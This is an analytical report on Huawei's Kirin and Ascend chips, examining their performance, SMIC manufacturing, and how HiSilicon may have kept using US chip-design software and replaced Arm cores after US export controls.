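The Kirin 9030's physical layout offers weak evidence about the software used to design it. TSMC offers N6 customers a dense cell library and a faster, larger one, and designers mix the two. SemiAnalysis found only dense cells in the Kirin 9030, even in its fastest core. Ahmad and Wagner think this likely reflects SMIC's smaller customer base and a more limited supply of design skills and EDA software in China. The customer base alone might explain it, because each extra library costs a foundry money to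 develop. The team also examined only a few places on the chip.

#### Performance against rivals

The Kirin 9030 Pro performs roughly like an Android flagship from three years earlier. Its fastest core does about as much work per clock cycle as Arm's Cortex-X2, a 2021 design. The fastest core in Apple's M5 does 60% more per cycle than Huawei's and is 2.7 times as fast overall. Power consumption is a bigger problem. Apple's low-power core is 20% faster than Huawei's fastest core on integer work, yet it draws 1 watt while Huawei's draws 4.5. Graphics improved most, with a 70% gain over the Kirin 9020 in one standard test, but the newest Qualcomm and MediaTek chips are still about two and a half times as fast in that test. Ahmad and Wagner attribute the gap both to SMIC's older process and to Huawei's core designs.

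The evidence for the Kirin 9050 Pro is thinner. The Chinese review channel Geekerwan had a laboratory slice one open. Bùi's *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* reports the channel's finding that SMIC made the computing die on N+3 and the second die, which holds the caches, on N+2. Neither Huawei nor SMIC has confirmed this. IT之家's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026) gives the same two processes, but its source is a social media user who had studied photographs of the dies, so it adds little support.

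Geekerwan's scores in the Geekbench 7 processor test appear in 快科技's *韬定律表现如何！麒麟9050完整性能测试* (2026):

| Chip | Single core | All cores |
|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9030 Pro | 1,596 | 6,802 |
| Kirin 9050 Pro | 1,813 | 8,159 |
| Qualcomm Snapdragon 8 Gen 3 | 1,987 | 7,126 |
| MediaTek Dimensity 9400 | 2,520 | 8,571 |
| Apple A19 Pro | 3,421 | 10,099 |

In Geekbench 7, the new Kirin scores 14% higher than its predecessor on a single core and 20% higher on all cores. It scores about half as high as Apple's chip on a single core and four fifths as high on all cores. Geekbench 7 had not been adapted to Huawei's operating system, so the cores ran below full speed. 快科技 estimates that the chip's real performance is 10 to 15% higher.

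Huawei advertised a 42% improvement, but reports disagree on the baseline. APP's *Huawei unveils high-performance chip for first time in 6 years*, citing the People's Daily, gives it as the 9030 Pro. TrendForce's *Huawei, Xiaomi Unveil New Foldables on Same Day* (2026) gives it as the previous folding phone, which used the older Kirin 9020. TrendForce's baseline fits Geekerwan's scores much better.

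### Ascend accelerators and the dies from TSMC

The record for the Ascend chips is less complete. He Tingbo dates the Ascend 910C to 2025 and the 950 to 2026, but gives no foundry, process or clock speed for either.

| Chip | Year | Who made the processor dies | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910 | 2019 | TSMC, 7 nm with EUV | Huawei |
| Ascend 910B | by 2023 | SMIC, 7 nm class; TSMC for some | Analysts for SMIC; a TechInsights teardown for TSMC |
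| Ascend 910C | 2025 | As for the 910B, with two dies in a package | Analysts; TechInsights found TSMC dies in samples |
| Ascend 950 | 2026 | Not disclosed, presumably SMIC | Inference |

In 2024 TechInsights took apart an Ascend 910B and found a processor die from TSMC, four years after TSMC's last permitted delivery to Huawei. TSMC told the US government and stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that had ordered a matching die. Sophgo was not on the Entity List when it placed the order, so TSMC could treat it as an ordinary customer. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei, but the Commerce Department added it to the list in January 2025. Lennart Heim, then a researcher at the think tank RAND, estimated that TSMC had made almost three million dies of this design and that most had probably ended up with Huawei.

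The logic was that of Huawei's accelerator, so HiSilicon most likely designed that logic. It is less clear whether HiSilicon or Sophgo turned it into a finished layout, which required TSMC's 7 nm PDK and software that could read it. HiSilicon had both from its own 7 nm chips of 2018 and 2019, and could have prepared the layout on tools it already owned. Sophgo could lawfully license current American tools and receive TSMC's files. No public evidence shows which company did the layout, and they may have shared the work.

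In either case, HiSilicon most likely designed these dies with American software, because TSMC's 7 nm process was developed alongside Synopsys and Cadence tools, which fully supported it. An Ascend 910B with a TSMC die is therefore weak evidence that Huawei had replaced its design software. An Ascend with an SMIC die is stronger evidence, since someone had to redo the layout for SMIC's process. Ascend sales figures include both kinds, so they can't measure what HiSilicon can design for a Chinese factory.

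Future Ascend chips may be even harder to trace to a factory. According to Ahmad and Wagner, SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to the Hua Hong group, another Chinese foundry, at the government's direction. TrendForce's *Huawei Expands Tau Scaling Law V2 Paper* reports that Huawei plans to bring the stacked structure of the 9050 Pro to its accelerators with the Ascend 990, around 2030.

### The count of 381 chips

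On 25 May 2026 Huawei (2026) announced that it had designed and mass-produced 381 chips over the previous six years, an average of a little over five a month. He Tingbo gives the period as May 2020 to May 2026 and the markets as mobile, AI, automotive, industrial and infrastructure. The period begins in the month when Washington moved to cut HiSilicon off from its foundries.

If the count is roughly right, HiSilicon never stopped designing chips. Each of those chips had to go through simulation, layout and signoff, and needed at least one set of masks. Doing that five times a month requires a stable design flow and enough working copies of each tool for many teams at once, which a few improvised programs couldn't provide.

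The count of 381 is much less informative about advanced chips, because Huawei has not published a list. At most eight chips in the two tables above could fall within the period, or about 2% of the total. HiSilicon has designed other advanced chips, such as server processors, but nobody outside Huawei can tell how many of the 381 are large processors and how many are small radio, power or camera chips made on processes that have barely changed in a decade. A design tool from 2018 is still perfectly good for a 28 nm chip. Outsiders also don't know whether two versions of one processor count once or twice.

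The starting date also inflates the count, because the 381 chips include some whose design began before May 2019, when Synopsys and Cadence still fully supported HiSilicon. A chip that entered volume production in the summer of 2020 had been in design for a year or more. Huawei says all 381 are based on its "Tau Scaling Law", a design principle it first presented publicly on the day it announced the count.

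In her acknowledgements, He Tingbo thanks Huawei's "foundry, equipment, EDA, and system partners" without naming them. This suggests that at least some of the design software, or help with it, came from other companies.

### The claim of no US-made components

Huawei launched the Kirin 9050 Pro on 7 September 2026. It was the first new Kirin the company had introduced at a flagship launch since the Mate 40, according to Xinhua's *Huawei unveils high-performance Kirin 9050 Pro chip* (2026). A week later, in *Huawei says its new smartphone chip is entirely free of any US-made components*, Amir (2026) reported Huawei's claim that the chip contained no American parts.

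TechRepublic's *Huawei’s $3,000 Mate XT2 Takes Aim at Apple’s Foldable Plans* (2026) reports that Huawei describes the core components of the Mate XT2's chip as free of technologies that the United States restricts. 凤凰网科技's *华为Mate XT2亮出全自研核心芯片，日媒称已摆脱美国限制* (2026) traces similar wording to Nikkei Asia, which called the phone Huawei's first tri-fold with core chips not subject to US supply limits. By that account, the phrase refers mainly to the design of the processor, graphics, AI and modem blocks, all of which Huawei developed itself. Huawei did not disclose the suppliers of all the phone's parts.

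None of these versions mentions design software, and a statement about components would not cover it. Components are parts of the finished product, such as a memory chip or a circuit block, while the program that checked the timing stays on a server in Shenzhen. HiSilicon could truthfully say that the 9050 Pro has no American parts even if it used a ten-year-old copy of PrimeTime to design the chip, although US export rules would then treat the design as a product of American software.

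TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro (Huawei Mate 80 Series) Advanced Packaging* (2026) describes the previous chip as "fully manufactured in China", a more careful claim that is also limited. SemiAnalysis found memory from South Korea's Samsung stacked on top of the processor in some phones, so the claim evidently covers the processor and its packaging but not the memory or the software.

Amir recalls that Huawei made a similar claim in 2019, when it declared its phones America-free. But HiSilicon had largely designed the processors in that year's phones before the cut-off, almost certainly with tools from Synopsys and Cadence.

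## How could HiSilicon keep using US design software?

The usual explanation is that HiSilicon kept using the American tools it already had. It had installed them lawfully before May 2019, and the Entity List did not require it to delete them. Six months after the listing, Stewart Randall, the consultant who estimated the vendors' market shares, wrote in TechNode that HiSilicon's engineers had the tools and knew how to use them, so new chips "through 2020" would be no surprise. Randall was less sure about the time after that, when the licences might run out.

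The question came up again in 2023, when Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro with a 7 nm-class processor. Dan Hutcheson, vice chair of TechInsights, discussed it in a Nikkei Asia webinar, according to the Taiwanese technology newspaper DIGITIMES. He said there was no need to doubt HiSilicon's designers, but asked, "where did the EDA tools come from?" He added that examining the chip could not settle the question. He guessed that Huawei had made major progress with its own tools, much as it had written a phone operating system within 13 or 14 months of losing Android. That comparison seems generous, because Huawei could build a phone system partly from open-source code, but no open-source signoff tool was ready for a 7 nm phone processor.

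The most direct evidence for the old-licence explanation is one anonymous remark. A former employee of HiSilicon's Belgian subsidiary told DIGITIMES that the company bought an enormous number of ten-year licences in 2019, when the US imposed its ban, and that the tools already supported 7 nm. If this is right, HiSilicon can lawfully run those tools until 2029. However, the remark doesn't identify the vendor, and a purchase after 16 May 2019 would have needed a US export licence. Huawei had a reason to buy before that date, because Washington had already cut off ZTE, another Chinese telecoms company, in 2018.

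### When would ordinary licences have run out?

If HiSilicon had renewed all its licences on 15 May 2019, the last day it could, an average Synopsys licence would have run out in late January 2022 and a typical Cadence one between May 2021 and May 2022. This is the most favourable case, since real contracts would have been partly used up by then. TrendForce's *Synopsys Reportedly Resumes Limited Sales in China* (2025) cites a Chinese news site's report that Synopsys contracts run for two to three and a half years. The longest of these would have lasted until November 2022.

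HiSilicon needs the signoff tools until it tapes out a chip, well before a phone with that chip goes on sale. The table below assumes a one-year gap for manufacturing, testing and building up stock. The real gap is not public and could easily be some months shorter or longer.

| Chip | Phone on sale | Layout finished, if a year earlier | Licence term needed from May 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9000S | August 2023 | August 2022 | 3.3 years |
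| Kirin 9010 | April 2024 | April 2023 | 3.9 years |
| Kirin 9020 | Late 2024 | Late 2023 | 4.5 years |
| Kirin 9030 | Late 2025 | Late 2024 | 5.5 years |
| Kirin 9050 Pro | September 2026 | September 2025 | 6.3 years |

HiSilicon may have designed the Kirin 9000S before its US software licences expired, which is more plausible than the chip's launch date suggests. A Synopsys licence of average length would have expired about seven months too early, but one of three and a half years would have lasted just long enough. No licence of ordinary length would have covered the later chips. If HiSilicon designed those lawfully with American tools, it must have held perpetual or unusually long licences. Otherwise, it used the tools without a valid licence, had access to someone else's licence, or had other software. The explanation may also differ between steps of the design process.

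Perpetual licences could well explain part of HiSilicon's continued use of US design software. Cadence sold a small number of them, and Synopsys also reported maintenance income from perpetual licences in 2019. A copy last updated in 2012 would be little use for designing a FinFET chip. But if HiSilicon had paid for maintenance until the listing in May 2019, it would have kept the versions current at that time.

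The same TrendForce report weakens the old-licence explanation, because Synopsys apparently issues a new key each year, even within a longer contract. If it did so for HiSilicon in 2019 and then stopped, the tools would have locked by about May 2020, whatever the contract's end date. It is not public whether Synopsys sent any more keys. The Bureau did not spell out until December 2024 that keys need the same permission as the software, so before then a vendor might have thought the rule was open to argument. But Synopsys seems to have been cautious. It told its staff to suspend updates to Huawei and put new sales of circuit blocks on hold, according to a Nikkei report summarised in CDRinfo's *Huawei Loses Access to Chip Design Updates from Synopsys*. In its results for that spring, Synopsys told investors that it could book no new business with one customer and its affiliates.

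The ten-year story can be tested a little, because Synopsys publishes the average length of the renewable licences it signs each quarter. The figure was about 2.9 years for the quarter to January 2019, 2.7 for the quarter to April and 2.4 for the quarter to July, when the listing took effect. Suppose one ten-year contract had made up a tenth of the value signed in the quarter to April, and the rest had averaged 2.7 years. The overall average would then have been

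0.9 × 2.7 + 0.1 × 10 ≈ 3.4 years

The figures show no such jump. But expecting one assumes that Synopsys weights the average by value, which it doesn't specify. HiSilicon could also have bought from Cadence or Mentor, or bought perpetual licences, which the average leaves out. And a purchase that seemed enormous to someone in an office in Belgium might have been small in Synopsys' worldwide accounts. The figures make a very large ten-year deal with Synopsys unlikely, but they don't rule out a smaller one.

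### Cadence software after the cut-off

HiSilicon's Cadence software may have kept changing after May 2019, although the old-licence explanation assumes that it stopped then. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Cadence Design Systems*, issued in July 2025, found that Huawei downloaded Cadence software between 29 May 2019 and 14 April 2021, after it was added to the Entity List. Cadence had procedures for cutting off listed customers, but "system-level gaps" left its download system open to them. SMIC, which was added to the list in December 2020, also downloaded software between April and December 2021. Cadence admitted the violations and agreed to a civil penalty of $95.3 million, although 58 of the 61 charges concerned a different customer.

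The Bureau noted that Cadence had not supplied the keys needed to use "the majority" of these downloads. Some of the remaining files may not have needed a key, or a key issued before the listing may have opened a newer version of the same tool. The order doesn't give the number of downloads, the names of the programs or the part of Huawei that downloaded them.

Huawei obtained Cadence software for almost two years after it lost the right to do so. It is not known whether Huawei could run any of the important programs. If it could, its newest Cadence tools dated from as late as April 2021, 28 months before the Mate 60 Pro went on sale.

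### How a frozen tool ages

Design software with a valid key works the same in 2026 as it did in 2019. In 2025, Washington restricted sales of design software to all of China for several weeks. Caixin Global (2025) reported that on 29 May mainland customers could not download software from Cadence or Siemens's layout checker, Calibre. But they could keep using what they had already installed until their contracts ended.

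Bugs are the first problem, though perhaps not the worst. Synopsys' *Form 10-Q* (2022) warns investors that software often contains errors, especially in new products and new versions. A team that stays on one version learns its faults and writes scripts to avoid them, so the first year or two without updates may bring few problems. More appear when a new chip needs something the old version handles badly, such as a much larger block. HiSilicon can't report the fault and get a corrected program, as a normal customer would, so it has to find a way around it, for example by cutting the block in two and accepting a worse layout where the halves meet.

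Ageing computers are also a problem. Vendors normally tie a licence key to one server, so when that server breaks, even the owner of a perpetual licence may have to ask the vendor for a new key. Old versions of the software may also need an old operating system. The number of copies HiSilicon can run at once stays fixed too, which is a constraint for a company that says it brings more than five chips a month into production.

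Emulators are harder to keep running than software because they are hardware, which can break down. The Bureau of Industry and Security describes Cadence engineers visiting another Chinese customer to install Cadence's design hardware and fix faults. HiSilicon could not lawfully get US-origin replacement parts for its own emulators, and an emulator bought for the chips of 2018 may not have enough capacity for those of 2026.

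### The files SMIC would have to write

For N+2 and later N+3, HiSilicon needed SMIC to write a process design kit in formats that its old tools could read.

Eric Chen, an analyst at DIGITIMES Research, suggested to DIGITIMES that HiSilicon could have adjusted the design of its earlier Kirin 9000. That would have saved much of the work of writing and simulating the circuits. But HiSilicon still had to redo the layout, because the Kirin 9000 used TSMC's 5 nm cells.

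The layout rules are a large part of the kit. They specify, for example, how close two wires may run, how far a wire must extend past a contact, and which shapes may share a mask. SMIC has to write each rule in the language of HiSilicon's layout checker, and it can test the rules on small layouts that contain deliberate mistakes. The routing program needs a simpler version of the same rules so that it avoids most violations. If the old router can't express one of these rules, it will keep drawing forbidden shapes, which engineers have to remove with scripts or by hand.

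SMIC also has to supply device models, which predict how each transistor behaves. It makes test transistors of several sizes and measures their current at many voltages and temperatures. Then it adjusts the parameters in a set of equations until the calculated currents match the measured ones. The industry had standard equations for FinFETs years before 2019, and the simulators of that time could use them, so simulating a new FinFET process on an old simulator mostly requires new parameter values.

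The timing libraries are built on these models. Engineers simulate every standard cell and record how long it takes to switch, depending on how sharply the input changes and how much wiring the output has to drive. Take a gate with two inputs. Either input can make the output rise or fall, which gives four delays to record. If the table covers seven input slopes and seven output loads, the gate needs

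4 × 7 × 7 = 196 values

A library of 1,000 such cells, calculated for 20 combinations of voltage, temperature and manufacturing quality, would need almost four million values. These are round numbers for illustration, but computers do the work because there are so many values to calculate. Checking the results matters because a wrong value for one cell affects every copy of that cell on the chip. The extraction program needs its own tables for the wiring layers.

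None of this requires help from a Synopsys or Cadence engineer. Most of it is data in documented formats, so a program from 2019 can read a file that SMIC wrote in 2024. SMIC could also draw on earlier experience, because it was free to work with the American vendors on its first FinFET process until the US put it on the Entity List too.

HiSilicon loses qualification by the vendor. When a foundry and a vendor compare a timing tool against test chips from a new process and find it slightly wrong, the vendor can correct the program. SMIC and HiSilicon can run the same comparison, but they can only adjust the data or leave a safety margin. If the engineers trust their timing results only to within 5%, they have to design every path in the Kirin 9030 Pro's fastest core to finish in about 346 trillionths of a second instead of 364. The chip still works, but it is slower or uses more power than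 it should. Outsiders can't separate that loss from the effect of SMIC's slower transistors.

Old design tools may not be able to keep up with foundries' updates. Drawing on several Chinese writers, Richardson and Aarne estimate in *Holes In the Chip Design Software Export Controls* that foundries update their process design kits about once a month and generally support only the latest version. A designer using an old tool soon falls behind, and the foundry notices. Richardson and Aarne make this point about unlicensed copies, but it would apply to any version that no longer receives updates.

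This argument is good for TSMC, which has hundreds of other customers to serve, but much weaker for SMIC. Huawei is the best-known customer for SMIC's most advanced processes, so SMIC has a strong reason to keep its files readable by whatever software version HiSilicon runs. This is an inference from the two companies' interests, since no public document shows which versions SMIC supports.

### Why old tools still suit a 7 nm process

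HiSilicon has been lucky, in a sense, that SMIC has never offered it a process finer than its design tools had already handled. The Kirin 9000, released in October 2020, was a 5 nm chip. If we again allow one year between finished layout and release, HiSilicon finished the layout in the autumn of 2019, some months after Synopsys and Cadence had to stop helping. So the company had probably completed one leading-edge design with frozen or nearly frozen tools before it needed SMIC for a flagship phone.

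N+2 and N+3 are both FinFET processes, and even N+3, the newer one, still belongs to the 7 nm class, according to *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026). A design tool that can handle fins, split masks and high wire resistance therefore has most of the features needed for either process. Designers probably had to improvise most with N+3's densest wiring and the narrow breaks between neighbouring cells.

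If SMIC obtained EUV machines, the old tools would probably still be usable, because HiSilicon had already designed chips with EUV layers for TSMC. A change to gate-all-around transistors would be much more serious. In these transistors, current flows through stacked sheets whose width the designer can vary. The tools then need different device equations, a new way to calculate the structure's electrical effects, and new rules for placing cells. Power wires on the back of the chip would also cause trouble, because a router written for wiring on one side cannot plan the other. Splitting a circuit across two stacked dies, as in the Kirin 9050 Pro, already strains the old tools, which can process each die separately but were not built to optimise a path that runs through both.

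### Unlicensed copies

The piracy that Randall described in TechNode in 2019 was still happening in 2025, when the Financial Times found smaller Chinese companies using unlicensed copies, according to 3DTested's *U.S. Ban on EDA software hits Chinese tech companies hard*. Neither report accuses Huawei. Industry experts suggested to DIGITIMES in 2023 that HiSilicon might have used pirated tools, but they offered no evidence.

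Randall thought an international company like Huawei could not get away with pirating design software, because it would face a team of lawyers. Richardson and Aarne agree, and rank piracy as the least likely of the three explanations they consider, since a vendor could sue Huawei in the foreign markets where it sells. The threat of a lawsuit still deters piracy, but the overall deterrent is perhaps weaker than in 2019. Before the listing, Huawei also risked losing its supply of tools, which has since been cut off. A vendor would also have trouble proving what runs on a private server in Shenzhen.

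In 2015 Synopsys discovered that outsiders had gained access to products and licence files on its customer delivery system, and it was still telling investors about this in 2022. It did not name the intruders, and no public evidence connects them with Huawei.

HiSilicon may also have kept using tools it had paid for after the licence term ended. Legally, that would be unlicensed use, but its engineers could have worked as before, with the same programs and scripts. The chips would look the same either way, so a teardown could not show whether the licence was expired or perpetual.

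### Supply through other companies

Richardson and Aarne consider intermediaries the most likely route. A Chinese company outside the Entity List might pass its American tools on to HiSilicon or do the design work itself. They cite the Bureau's small budget and the ease of setting up a shell company. Their evidence about Huawei in particular is thin. They mention a failed attempt to share licences through a joint project with the European chipmaker STMicroelectronics, and speculation about AMEDAC, a Chinese joint venture that Synopsys helped to set up in September 2019. They also repeat a rumour that Huawei signed a multi-year contract just before the controls of 2022. The rumour doesn't fit the dates, because American vendors had by then been barred from dealing with Huawei for three years.

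The Cadence case shows that a restricted buyer can obtain design software under another name for years. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, Cadence's Chinese subsidiary kept selling to the National University of Defense Technology, a military university, after the US added the university to the Entity List in February 2015. Cadence's records listed the customer as "Central South CAD Center", at an address that did not exist. One employee warned colleagues by email to be careful with the name because the subject was "too sensitive". Over five years the subsidiary sold or lent the centre about $45 million worth of hardware, software and circuit designs.

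The arrangement included help from Cadence's engineers, who visited the campus. An internal review in 2019 listed strong support for a 7 nm project among the aims for the account. When Cadence stopped dealing with the centre in 2020, it moved the software and circuit designs to Phytium, a chip designer with some of the same staff. A company supplied this way gets updates, keys and support like any other customer, so its tools aren't frozen. Nothing in the order suggests that Huawei had such an arrangement with Cadence, but the case makes the idea harder to dismiss.

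#### The Synopsys inquiry

In April 2022 Bloomberg, citing two people with knowledge of the matter, reported that the Commerce Department was investigating whether Synopsys had given HiSilicon design software through affiliates in China, for chips that SMIC would make. Tom's Hardware's *Synopsys Probed for Allegedly Supplying Chip Design Software to Chinese Companies* noted that the report did not specify which tools HiSilicon had supposedly received, or when. This is the only public allegation that names HiSilicon, an American vendor and SMIC together. If the allegation were true, old software would not be needed to explain how HiSilicon designed the Kirin 9000S.

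Synopsys denied any wrongdoing. It had already disclosed a subpoena from the Bureau of Industry and Security for information on transactions with certain Chinese entities, and said it believed it was "in full compliance with all applicable regulations". The department would not confirm an investigation, according to *Synopsys under investigation for China sales* (2022). In its next quarterly filing, Synopsys referred to subpoenas in the plural, repeated that it was complying with the rules and working with the Bureau, and said it could not ship controlled technology to listed companies or support them.

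No outcome is publicly known. Synopsys' *Form 10-K* (2024) still mentions the subpoenas among the risks to its business, as does its annual report for fiscal 2025. In both, the passage no longer includes the statements about full compliance and working with the Bureau. This change may not mean much, since companies shorten such passages for many reasons. The lack of a known outcome doesn't clear Synopsys either, because the Bureau's order against Cadence came more than three years after the last download it covered. However, a subpoena is a demand for documents, and the allegation still rests on two unnamed people.

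### Huawei's own tools

The remaining explanation, that HiSilicon stopped needing American software, is unlikely for the Kirin 9000S, given Huawei's own statements. In March 2023, Huawei's Eric Xu said that the company and its Chinese partners had built tools for designing chips at 14 nm and above and would verify them that year, TechCentral reported. By then HiSilicon must have finished or nearly finished designing the Kirin 9000S, which used a 7 nm-class process. Unless Xu was understating what Huawei had, HiSilicon used American tools for much of the layout and signoff, whether or not its licences were still valid.

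It is less clear which tools HiSilicon used to design the Kirin 9030. According to 凤凰网's *华为与行芯科技韬EDA工具链亮相，已完成芯片项目串联验证* (2026), Huawei and the Chinese vendor Phlexing began developing process design kits together in 2024, around the time HiSilicon would have been laying out the chip. Phlexing's chairman did not announce until November 2026 that the two companies had linked Chinese tools into one chain and tried it on an actual chip project. That was still news a year after the Kirin 9030 went on sale, so HiSilicon probably designed the chip using Chinese tools for the steps where they were good enough and old American tools for the rest.

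## What replaced licensed processor cores and other bought-in circuit blocks?

Even a complete set of Chinese design tools would not have made HiSilicon independent, because it used to license much of the circuitry in its chips as IP cores. All eight processor cores in the Kirin 9000 of 2020 were designs from Arm, a British company that licenses processor technology to chip designers, and so was the 24-core graphics unit, according to Yole Group. The neural processing unit (NPU), which runs AI models, was Huawei's own. HiSilicon has since replaced the Arm cores step by step:

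| Block | Kirin 9000 (2020) | Kirin 9000S (2023) | Kirin 9030 Pro (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large and medium processor cores | Arm Cortex-A77 | Huawei TaiShan | Huawei TaiShan |
| Small processor cores | Arm Cortex-A55 | Arm Cortex-A510, by most accounts | Huawei TaiShan |
| Graphics | Arm Mali-G78 | Huawei Maleoon 910 | Huawei Maleoon 935 |
| AI | Huawei Da Vinci | Huawei's own | Huawei's own |

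The TaiShan cores still depend on Arm in one respect, because they use its instruction set.

### Two kinds of Arm licence

An instruction set defines the commands a processor accepts and exactly what each one does. An app compiled for Arm's instruction set runs on any processor that follows it, whoever designed the circuits. Arm can therefore license both the instruction set and its own circuit designs.

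*What the new Arm v9 architecture means for China* (Randall, 2021) explains that most of Arm's Chinese customers license a finished core and build it into their chips. An architecture licence provides specifications and a test suite, but no circuit. The customer's engineers design the core and use the tests to check that it meets the specifications. This takes so much time and money that only a handful of companies do it, including Apple and Qualcomm. In 2021, Huawei and the server-chip designer Phytium were the only Chinese companies with an architecture licence for v8, the version of Arm's instruction set then in general use.

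Huawei announced its Arm v8 architecture licence in September 2013 and said it could use the architecture to design its own cores (Huawei, 2013). The contract is not public, but Huawei's chairman Guo Ping called the licence "perpetual" in a September 2019 interview for Fudzilla's *Huawei discounts ARM API fears* (2019). Randall also describes architecture licences as permanent once granted.

### Arm's suspension and return

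On 16 May 2019, the day Huawei's listing took effect, Arm told its staff to halt "all active contracts, support entitlements, and any pending engagements" with Huawei, according to BBC's *Huawei*. Arm, which has several American offices, including one in Texas, believed the rules applied because its designs contained "US origin technology". Staff were to politely decline to discuss technical matters if a Huawei engineer raised them at an industry event.

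This was less serious for Huawei than some predicted. The BBC's report quoted an analyst who called it an "insurmountable obstacle". HiSilicon could still use the designs it had, but a source at Arm thought it would probably have to rebuild its next unfinished processor from scratch. TechNode's *Arm restores ties with Huawei* (2019) reported that Arm confirmed on 25 September that it would keep supplying HiSilicon, and the Kirin 9000 came out a year later with Arm cores.

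Arm gave its legal reasoning in October. After a review, it had concluded that the v8 architecture and its successor were of non-US origin, and it had told the US government so, according to The Register's *We can go our own Huawei!* (2019). The Register took this to cover finished cores too, but Arm's statement mentions only the architectures. This could matter because Arm's office in Austin, Texas, contributes to many of its high-performance designs. Randall warned in 2021 that the US government might eventually decide that this work brings those designs under US control.

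A company that designs its own cores doesn't need Arm's most powerful finished ones, which later became harder to sell anywhere in China. In 2023 Arm told investors that it needed hard-to-get export licences for some of them, including the fastest in its Neoverse server line (Export Compliance Daily, 2023). Tom's Hardware's *Arm to sell its new AGI CPU in China* reports that Arm can't license its Neoverse V cores to Chinese companies at all.

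When Arm launched the v9 architecture in March 2021, it said that US export rules didn't cover this version either. A spokeswoman said it was not known whether Huawei had moved to license it, according to the South China Morning Post's *British firm Arm says new chip tech could be licensed to Huawei*. Randall thought Huawei should buy a v9 licence while it could, even without a foundry to make the chips. Huawei may not have done so, since Notebookcheck's *HiSilicon Kirin XE90* lists the 2026 laptop version of the Kirin 9030 Pro as a v8 processor.

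### TaiShan processor cores

HiSilicon had started designing its own cores before it lost any supplier. In January 2019 Huawei presented the Kunpeng 920, a 64-core server processor based on its Armv8 licence (AIwire's *Call to ARM*, 2019). The processor used the TaiShan v110, Huawei's first custom core.

The TaiShan v110 is a useful measure of HiSilicon's skill because TSMC made it on the same 7 nm node as Arm's Neoverse N1, and the American software vendors were still supporting HiSilicon at the time. Chips and Cheese's *Huawei’s Kunpeng 920 and TaiShan v110 CPU Architecture* tested a 24-core version from a Huawei network card with SPEC CPU2017, a standard set of programs for measuring processors. On a single core, the v110 was 22.5% faster than Arm's older Cortex-A72, but the N1 was 52% faster than the v110. The N1 also fitted twice as much second-level cache into the same area. The exact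 performance gap is uncertain because one of the v110's results may have come from a bad run and the two chips have different memory systems, but export controls or an inferior factory can't be the cause.

HiSilicon then adapted its server cores for phones, people with direct knowledge of the work said in a 2023 Ars Technica report excerpted in Slashdot's *Huawei's New SoC Features Processor Cores Designed In-House*. The phone chips' larger cores use simultaneous multithreading, which lets one core work on two streams of instructions at once. This also fits a server origin, because the feature is common in servers but missing from Arm's usual phone cores. The operating system counts each of these larger cores twice, so the Kirin 9010, with four larger and four small cores, appears to have 12.

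The first phone version was weak. In tests reported in Gadgetbyte Nepal's *Huawei Kirin 9000S* (2023), the largest core in the Kirin 9000S was slower than the Arm Cortex-X1 in Qualcomm's Snapdragon 888 and drew about 1 watt more. But the 9000S was 4% faster than the Kirin 9000 in a single-core test, despite its lower clock speed and older process (3DTested's *Huawei's sanctions-evading Kirin 9000S tested*).

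The next chip, the Kirin 9010, is better evidence of progress in design, because SMIC made both chips on the same process. HiSilicon widened the largest core's decoder, the part that reads incoming instructions, from six instructions per clock cycle to eight. It also raised the number of units for whole-number arithmetic from four to six. The blogger tphuang, in *Kirin 9010*, reports that the core did 25% more integer work per cycle at a 12% lower clock speed. Together, these changes give

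1.25 × 0.88 = 1.10

which matches the 10% gain that early tests of the phone found. The improvement therefore came from the circuit design and not from a faster process.

Ahmad and Wagner found that the Kirin 9030 Pro's medium cores did 17% more integer work per cycle than the 9020's, and its small cores 14% more. They take this as a sign that HiSilicon had tuned the cores as well as shrinking them. Larger caches probably account for part of the gain, though. The small cores' shared cache doubled from 2 to 4 MiB, and SMIC's denser process helped make room for it.

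Estimates differ on how far HiSilicon's TaiShan cores trail Arm's. tphuang placed the largest core of the Kirin 9010 about halfway between Arm's Cortex-X2 and X3 in work per cycle. Ahmad and Wagner rated the newer core in the Kirin 9030 Pro lower, about level with the X2. Since the X2 dates from 2021, their rating would put HiSilicon four years behind Arm in late 2025.

#### Whose small cores?

It is less clear when HiSilicon stopped using Arm's small cores. The tests of the Kirin 9000S identified its small cores as Arm's Cortex-A510. PhoneArena's *More details are leaked about the chip* lists the same core in the Kirin 9020, but Ahmad and Wagner label that chip's small cores as TaiShan. The small cores' lack of multithreading doesn't settle the question, because those in the Kirin XE90 also lack it and Notebookcheck lists them as TaiShan.

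Arm introduced the A510 in 2021, two years after Huawei's listing, so if the 9000S contains it, HiSilicon got at least one finished Arm core after the cut-off. Arm may have supplied it because it considered the A510 free of US control, as it did the v9 architecture. That is more likely than PhoneArena's explanation that Arm was already working on the core before the listing, because the US rules don't depend on when work on an item began.

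Huawei has renamed the processor cores in the Kirin 9050 Pro. Electronics For You's *Mobile Processor Targets AI-Heavy Workloads* calls them LinxiCore, while TechNode's *Huawei unveils Kirin 9050 Pro chip* (2026) calls them Lingxi. They still use multithreading, so they may well be a further development of TaiShan.

### Maleoon graphics and Da Vinci AI cores

HiSilicon could replace Arm's graphics unit without an instruction-set licence. Games send their drawing commands through a standard programming interface, and a driver translates them into the graphics chip's own instructions. HiSilicon could therefore design its own instructions, as long as it also wrote a good driver.

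The first Maleoon GPU, in the Kirin 9000S, was 33% slower than the Arm GPU in the Kirin 9000, according to 3DTested. SMIC made the 9000S on an older process, so the difference doesn't show how good HiSilicon's design was. The Kirin 9010 had much the same graphics performance as the 9000S.

The Maleoon 935 in the Kirin 9030 Pro is much faster than the 920 in the Kirin 9020, but mostly because it is bigger. It has 50% more compute units and an 11% higher clock speed, which should make it about

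1.50 × 1.11 ≈ 1.67

times as fast. That accounts for nearly all of the 70% gain already mentioned. Ahmad and Wagner report a 79% gain in another graphics test, so better use of each unit explains only a small part of the improvement. The 935 is also Huawei's first graphics unit with dedicated circuits for ray tracing, a method of calculating realistic light and shadow. In that task it performs about as well as Apple's A16 of 2022.

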